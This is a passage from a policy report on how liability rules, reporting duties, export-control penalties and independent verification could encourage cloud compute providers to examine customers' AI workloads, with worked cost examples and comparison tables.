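The two lapses provide a rough test of the protection. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression of companies that had already decided to share.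 The lapses were also short, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law, so they might react differently to a permanent expiry.

Companies and experts still describe liability as an obstacle. A review by several inspectors general found that legal and competitive concerns had affected sharing by private companies despite the Act, according to Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain*. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts GAO consulted considered uncertainty over liability a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. The Act does not specifically mention AI, which may make its protection hard to rely on.

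Congress also passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service says Congress thought this necessary to give the government a more complete picture of attacks. The requirement had not taken effect by late November 2026 because the detailed rule, due in October 2025, was still under review at the White House.

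Some compute providers can already use the 2015 Act. It protects the kind of monitoring a provider does to find stolen accounts or intruders on its machines, and it might also cover checking whether a rented cluster is attacking other networks. It would not cover a search for pirated books or a barred buyer, because it protects monitoring for cybersecurity purposes only. Cybersecurity is also an easier case for voluntary action, because a company that watches for intruders is protecting itself and would have a reason to look even without the Act. A provider that examines a paying customer's training data is mostly protecting strangers.

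### Comparing the three fields

| | Banking | Pollution | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or choice | Duty to monitor and report | Duty to obey pollution rules, but auditing and using the Audit Policy are a choice | Choice under the 2015 Act |
| Protection for the finder | Immunity for reporting, and secrecy for the report | Lower penalties, plus privilege or immunity in some states | Immunity for monitoring and sharing, with no new duty to act |
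| False alarms | Very many | Probably few, but many disclosures concern minor violations | Unmeasured, though quality was a persistent problem |
| Did the incentive depend on inspections? | Reporting rose after inspections in Italy | Probably, but the studies disagree | The Act relies on none, and participation in the main programme fell |

Protection from liability seems to work best where a firm already has another reason to look. Banks have a legal duty to look, and the factories in Short and Toffel's data disclosed more after enforcement. Among companies that share information about cyber threats, the strongest reason is self-defence, and two short lapses in protection made little visible difference. This agrees with the worked examples of compute providers, in which a liability shield changed nothing until the provider had something else to gain by looking. But the fields differ in many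 other ways, and no study compared them directly.

Reporting duties can also lead to excessive reporting. Banking produces by far the most reports of the three fields, and the authorities follow up on few of them. A company that discloses a violation under the Audit Policy has usually confirmed it first, because it is admitting its own wrongdoing. A bank reports suspicions about someone else and faces no penalty if it is wrong. Compute providers would be in the same position as banks, so a duty to report suspicious workloads would probably produce many false alarms unless providers had a reason to check before reporting.

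Inspectors would also need records to review. A bank examiner can sample past transfers and ask why the bank did not report them. An examiner could do the same with a compute provider's ownership checks and any power readings it had kept. But if the customer had used confidential computing, there would be no readable record of the code or data, so the examiner could not tell whether a careful provider would have found anything.

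## Legal designs that would reward examination

In the worked example, examining a workload under an actual-knowledge rule costs a compute provider $50,000 on average: $20,000 for the examination itself, $10,000 in lost customers, and $20,000 in liability for acting too late. Not examining it costs nothing. Lawmakers who want more examination can lower the cost of examining or raise the cost of not examining. Legislators and researchers have proposed ways to do both, and a few are already law.

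### Immunity for providers that look

Under a full immunity rule, a provider that examines workloads in good faith is not liable for harm from anything it finds, even if it acts too late. This goes further than Article 7 of the DSA, under which a host that acts too slowly can still be liable. In the worked example, full immunity would remove the $20,000 liability for acting late, but this matters only to a provider that already has some other reason to examine workloads.

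One danger is that a provider finds a fraud and keeps renting machines to the fraudster. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the provider, within a fixed period such as 30 days of discovering the fraud, to suspend the workload or record why it believed the customer had done nothing wrong. Victims of harm during that period would lose a claim, but under an actual-knowledge rule they would have had no claim against a provider that never looked.

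India has adopted a much narrower protection. An Indian intermediary keeps its safe harbor only if, among other conditions, it does not select or modify the information it carries. Under Rule 2(1B), in force since February 20, 2026, an intermediary does not breach that condition by removing material with reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, according to Mondaq's *Update Overview of the IT Intermediary Amendment Rules 2026*.

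The clause protects the removal, but what the intermediary learned still counts as knowledge. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* explains that intermediaries must act quickly once they become aware of unlawful synthetic material, whether on their own or through a complaint. In the worked example, the clause would not reduce the $50,000. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*, commenting on a further draft amendment, notes that the safe harbor still depends on due diligence.

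A US Senate bill, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, would limit the liability of approved cloud companies that store evidence of child sexual abuse for the police. According to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 3023*, the companies would have to encrypt the data, restrict staff access and pass yearly security audits. The bill appears to be still pending, and it protects storage, not searching. But lawmakers could attach similar conditions to immunity for examining workloads, so that it did not excuse careless handling of customers' files.

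### Metadata that does not count as knowledge of content

A second approach would stop courts from treating what a provider learns from usage metadata as knowledge of what the customer's files contain. This would make a low-effort first screen of the metadata legally safer, but it would not change the three drawbacks of a full examination.

Suppose screening a workload's billing records and power readings costs $500. The screen flags 10% of workloads, including 80% of the harmful ones, so about five in six flagged workloads are harmless. If the provider does nothing further, the harmful workloads it flagged cause an average of $160,000 in damage per workload screened (1.6% × $10m). A 5% chance that a court treats a flag as knowledge then adds $8,000 in expected liability per workload screened. The metadata rule removes that $8,000. The provider can then examine only the flagged workloads,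 which lowers the average cost of examination from $20,000 to $2,500 per workload, including the screen.

The protection should apply only when metadata is the provider's sole evidence. Once a credible tip arrives, the ordinary rules on knowledge would apply to everything the provider has. Critics could otherwise object that a company might have readings that show undisclosed training, invoices that don't match the customer's story, and a tip from a former employee, and still claim to know nothing.

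The rule would also need an exception for export controls. Under section 744.24, legality depends on who owns the customer, which a provider learns from identity records. Shielding those records would undo the one American rule that already gives providers a good reason to check.

No legislature appears to have proposed a metadata rule for compute providers. Courts may already provide most of the protection such a rule would offer, since the judges in *Athos* held that automated matches did not give YouTube knowledge of infringement. A statute would mainly help cautious lawyers, who cannot be sure that a court would treat a classifier's output the same way.

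### A duty of care above a compute threshold

Lawmakers could instead require any provider that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms, with a reasonable examination as a complete defence. This is the negligence rule in the worked example, where examining workloads costs the provider $30,000 and not examining them costs $200,000. On these figures, no other design by itself gives a provider enough reason to examine workloads.

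Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out what such a duty might involve. They proposed a threshold based on the total operations available to a customer, starting at about the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Above it, the provider would:

- verify the customer, its directors and its ultimate owners
- ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet it
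- watch for use that does not match the stated purpose
- report customers that fit a government list of high-risk features
- keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

Most customers of this size negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would usually know in advance that a lease would cross the threshold. For other customers, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

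Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, by a common estimate. The lease in the opening example could supply about 3.3 × 10^25, so the provider would have had to check the customer before giving it access to the chips. The engineer's discovery would also have mattered, because Egan and Heim say some kinds of use should prompt a new assessment, and one of their examples is a customer training a model when it was supposed to be running a finished one. They thought the scheme could work without opening anyone's code or data.

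The proposal would penalise providers for skipping the checks but would not make them liable for what customers do. No government appears to have adopted all of it. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, and the November 2026 export rule concerns ownership in particular countries.

**California's attempt.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained a shorter list of duties for firms that operate computing clusters. A cluster had to be capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. When a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model" (generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100m), the operator had to have written procedures to:

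- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeat the assessment each time
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut the customer's machines down promptly.

The opening lease would probably have fallen outside these duties, because it could supply only a third of 10^26 operations. Fines were also small for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10m for related violations. A $20,000 check would be worth doing to avoid a $50,000 fine only if the chance of being caught were above 40%. However, the attorney general could also have sought damages.

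California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have rewarded developers, but not cluster operators, for investigating. The "quality and rigor" of a developer's investigation would have been evidence, though not conclusive, that it had taken reasonable care. An operator that examined a customer thoroughly would have gained no protection from other claims. SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that California enacted in 2025, imposes no equivalent duties on operators.

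**What counts as reasonable.** A complete defence gives providers a reason to do whatever the standard requires and no more. Suppose a regulator accepts the two-stage procedure described above, in which the provider screens every workload and fully examines one in ten. The procedure would cost the provider $10,500 per workload, including lost customers, compared with $30,000 for examining everything. But it would save only $17,500 in examination costs while allowing an extra $36,000 of harm. The provider would choose it anyway, because the defence means it would not have to pay for that harm.

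Even so, the cheaper procedure prevents $144,000 of the $200,000 in expected harm, and a regulator could raise the standard as tools improve. The alternative is to make examination relevant but not conclusive, as SB 1047 did for developers. Providers would then have a reason to exceed the minimum, but would be less certain when they had done enough.

Enforcement matters at least as much as the wording. Egan and Heim point out that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A customer can also stay below the threshold by splitting a job among several providers. Egan and Heim would let providers compare customer lists, possibly with cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common. Competitors would want assurance that this did not break antitrust law.

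### Confidential reports to an authority

A reporting rule would let a provider report a suspicious workload to a designated authority in confidence, without liability to the customer or to victims for the report. If a prompt report counted as acting in time, the rule would remove the $20,000 for acting late. Because reports would be confidential, fewer innocent customers would find out they had been reported and leave. In the earlier example about suspected crimes under the DSA, those departures made up $3,000 of the $3,500 cost per workload.

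Providers in the United States first need legal permission to report what they find to the government. Current law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customer content or records to the government, even if they believe a foreign adversary is exploiting their service, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar introduced on June 26, 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

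The sponsors describe the bill differently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says it will require companies to verify their users' identities. That duty would do more to change providers' behaviour than a permission to report, which is useful to a provider that has already found something but gives nobody a reason to look. The bill does not appear to have become law.

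The *Cooper Davis and Devin Norring Act*, which Senator Marshall introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, would require communication services and remote computing services to report certain drug offences to the Attorney General. It appears not to have become law. If the duty starts only once a company knows of a crime, it has the same weakness as the duty to report child abuse material.

Secret reports can harm the people and companies they concern, as when a start-up loses a government contract because of a report it has never seen and cannot correct. A provider with full immunity also owes no damages for mistaken reports, and the experience of banks suggests that it would report too much.

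Lawmakers could limit the immunity to reports that a person has reviewed and that state specific reasons. The authority could delete unsupported reports after a fixed time and tell the customer once secrecy no longer served an investigation. These safeguards would not fully remove the unfairness, because an innocent customer could still be under investigation for months without knowing.

### Lower penalties for companies that disclose

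Under this design, a company that finds and reports its own violation pays a smaller penalty than one that waits for the authorities to find it. If disclosure halved a provider's liability for acting late, examining workloads would still cost it $40,000 in the worked example. US export enforcement is a real example of this kind of penalty reduction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) sets the starting point for penalties in cases that are not egregious. The starting point is up to half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if it didn't. BIS then adjusts the figure for the circumstances, within the legal maximum. A company that discovers a significant violation and chooses not to disclose it now faces a heavier penalty.

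The same rule raised the maximum starting penalty for a self-disclosed violation. That penalty was previously capped at $125,000, but it can now reach $50m for a $100m transaction.

Criminal enforcement has become more forgiving. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* explains that, under a March 2026 Justice Department policy, a company that discloses, cooperates and fixes the problem can normally expect not to be prosecuted. Under the earlier policy for national security cases, it could expect an agreement not to prosecute it if it met certain conditions.

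Bosch, the German engineering company, was the first to benefit from the Justice Department's new corporate enforcement policy in a national security case. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, describe how two Bosch subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72m of sensors and software without the necessary licences. Suppliers had warned Bosch that the rules might apply, and one had mentioned the penalty against Seagate, but Bosch's staff overlooked the warnings. After Bosch disclosed the sales, the department declined to prosecute and BIS fined it $36m, which was half the value of the exports but more than three times the $11.4m profit on them.

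**Whether half is enough.** Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of a provider's past leases, worth $86m, broke the export rules because a salesperson knew who really owned the customer. A $20,000 internal review would reveal this. If the provider reviews the lease and discloses any violation at half price, the average cost is:

$20,000 + (1% × $43m) = $450,000

A provider that doesn't review the lease risks the full $86m penalty, or $860,000 on average if BIS always caught violations. Reviewing is therefore cheaper only if BIS has more than a 52% chance of proving a violation. The threshold falls to 26% if BIS would impose the maximum of $172m on a provider that avoided looking. If disclosure removed the penalty altogether, the threshold would be about 2%.

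Penalising a company more heavily for finding a violation and staying silent can give it a reason not to look. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Feds Again Encourage Self-Disclosure of Export Control and Sanctions Violations* reports that BIS has tried to counter this by applying its warning against self-blinding to companies that choose not to investigate internally. BIS added that it judges a compliance programme partly by its success at finding problems.

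The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that BIS still imposes penalties after voluntary disclosures that touch on major policy concerns, such as semiconductors. The firm expects companies to become more inclined to handle violations internally if the government gets tougher on those that disclose them. BIS could respond by waiving penalties for a first, unintentional violation that the company found itself and stopped at once. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, and BIS would have to decide how careless a company could be and still qualify.

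A provider that discovers a dealer exported its chips unlawfully may value permission to keep using them more than a smaller fine. Since 2024, anyone has been able to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of such a violation and ask for that permission, even if another company committed it. In guidance issued on May 31, BIS (2026) also told genuine data centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using their existing chips. Both steps make it less risky for providers to review old purchases.

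BIS offers one reward that comes closer to encouraging companies to examine their customers. If a company reports someone else's violation and the report leads to enforcement, BIS can count it in the company's favour if the company later faces a penalty itself. But a company that expects never to break the rules gets little from that credit.

### Verification without disclosure

In the last design, an independent party or the hardware checks the workload and reports to the provider only whether the workload meets an agreed condition. In the worked example, the provider loses $24,500 because lawful customers leave when it reads their files. Verification could prevent most of that loss, although somebody would have to pay for the check.

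For the pirated books, the customer and the provider could agree on a program that compares the training files with digital fingerprints of known pirated copies. It would run inside the customer's protected machine, and the hardware would sign the result. The provider would see only a pass or a fail. If the check came before the training run, a customer that failed could remove the books and try again.

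The customer would also have to prove that it trained on the same files it submitted for checking. Egan and Heim mention "proof of training" as a possible method. Even a perfect proof covers only what someone thought to check. A fingerprint check may miss a book whose text has been slightly changed, and no list of fingerprints can show that a customer is planning a fraud.

A human auditor can exercise more judgment. SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and give the auditor access to unredacted material. Developers would have published a redacted report and given the attorney general the full one on request. A compute provider could accept such an audit in place of its own examination. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, who would then have a reason to be lenient, so a regulator would have to license or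 assign auditors.

American export policy for chips already includes independent testing. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, BIS requires a qualified outside laboratory to confirm the capabilities of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must name any who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. The laboratory tests hardware, which is much easier than checking what a customer later does with it.

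### The case against more examination

Most customers a provider examines have done nothing wrong, and even checks that open no files can be intrusive. Egan and Heim's list includes directors' home addresses, dates of birth and nationalities, all valuable to a thief. They also suggest treating managers' current affiliations with research institutions in a country of concern as a high-risk feature, so a lawful start-up could come under suspicion because of where its scientists work.

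A compute threshold limits how many people examination affects. SB 1047 would also have let operators ask for a company's contact details instead of an individual's. The metadata rule encourages providers to begin without opening files, and outside verification may make opening them unnecessary. Confidential reporting adds to the privacy problem, because customers may never find out what information the government holds about them.

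**Trade secrets.** A provider that also builds AI models could learn about a rival from its metadata as well as its code. A sudden rise in chip-hours, for example, may reveal that the rival is preparing a large new model.

Outside verification is the best protection against leaks to a rival, provided that the auditor does not also work for one. If a duty of care requires the provider itself to examine content, the law should at least separate the reviewers from the provider's model developers and bar any other use of what the reviewers learn. Immunity for misusing a customer's secrets would remove one of the few deterrents to stealing them.

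**Wrongful termination.** A duty of care could make providers too quick to cut customers off. In the worked example, a provider that would be liable for keeping a suspicious customer would do better to cut that customer off whenever the chance of harm exceeded 5% ($500,000 out of $10m). Of every 20 customers cut off with a 5% chance of harm, 19 would be innocent.

An innocent AI company could lose months of work if its compute provider terminated its lease. The law could require providers to give customers notice and a chance to respond first, except in emergencies, and could treat a reasonable decision to keep a customer as part of the provider's defence. Confidential reporting also helps, because the provider can tell an authority about its suspicion and continue the lease while the authority investigates. An immunity that prevented innocent customers from suing for breach of contract would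 weaken their protection against termination.

Egan and Heim warned that unilateral American rules could drive customers who value privacy to countries with weaker rules. They proposed an international body modelled on the one that sets standards against money laundering, with the threat of withholding American chips as a fallback. The November export rule already applies to data centres abroad because it is attached to the chips. But a duty to look for pirated books would be hard to attach to a chip, and other governments might not want to enforce it.

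A developer can also stay in the country and avoid its provider's checks by building its own data centre. For this reason, Egan and Heim considered extending their scheme to in-house computing. None of the six designs solves the problem of relocation, although customers would have less reason to move if the checks revealed little about them.

A strict rule could strengthen the biggest companies, which also compete with their own customers, because compliance costs more per lease for small providers. A compliance team costing $1m a year adds $1,000 to each lease for a provider with 1,000 large leases, and $50,000 for one with 20. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7bn on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

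A high computing threshold exempts most small firms, and several of them could share an independent auditor. But it also misses dangerous work that needs little computing power. Egan and Heim accept this, and note that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. AI-driven fraud might need even less computing power.

| Design | Change in the worked example | Closest real rule or proposal | Objections it helps with |
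|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Removes the $20,000 for acting late | India's Rule 2(1B), in force but much narrower | Legal risk for small providers |
| Metadata rule | Removes $8,000 of risk from a first screen | Apparently none | Surveillance |
| Duty of care above a threshold | Raises the cost of not looking to $200,000 and removes the $20,000 for acting late | Egan and Heim's scheme, not adopted as a whole, and SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Burden on small providers |
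| Confidential reporting | Removes the $20,000 for acting late and keeps more innocent customers | Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026 | Wrongful termination |
| Lower penalties for disclosure | Halves the $20,000 for acting late | US export enforcement policies, in force | None directly |
| Outside verification | Could save most of the $24,500 from departing customers | Chip testing under the January 2026 export rule, in force for hardware only | Surveillance, trade secrets and, with shared auditors, the burden on small providers |
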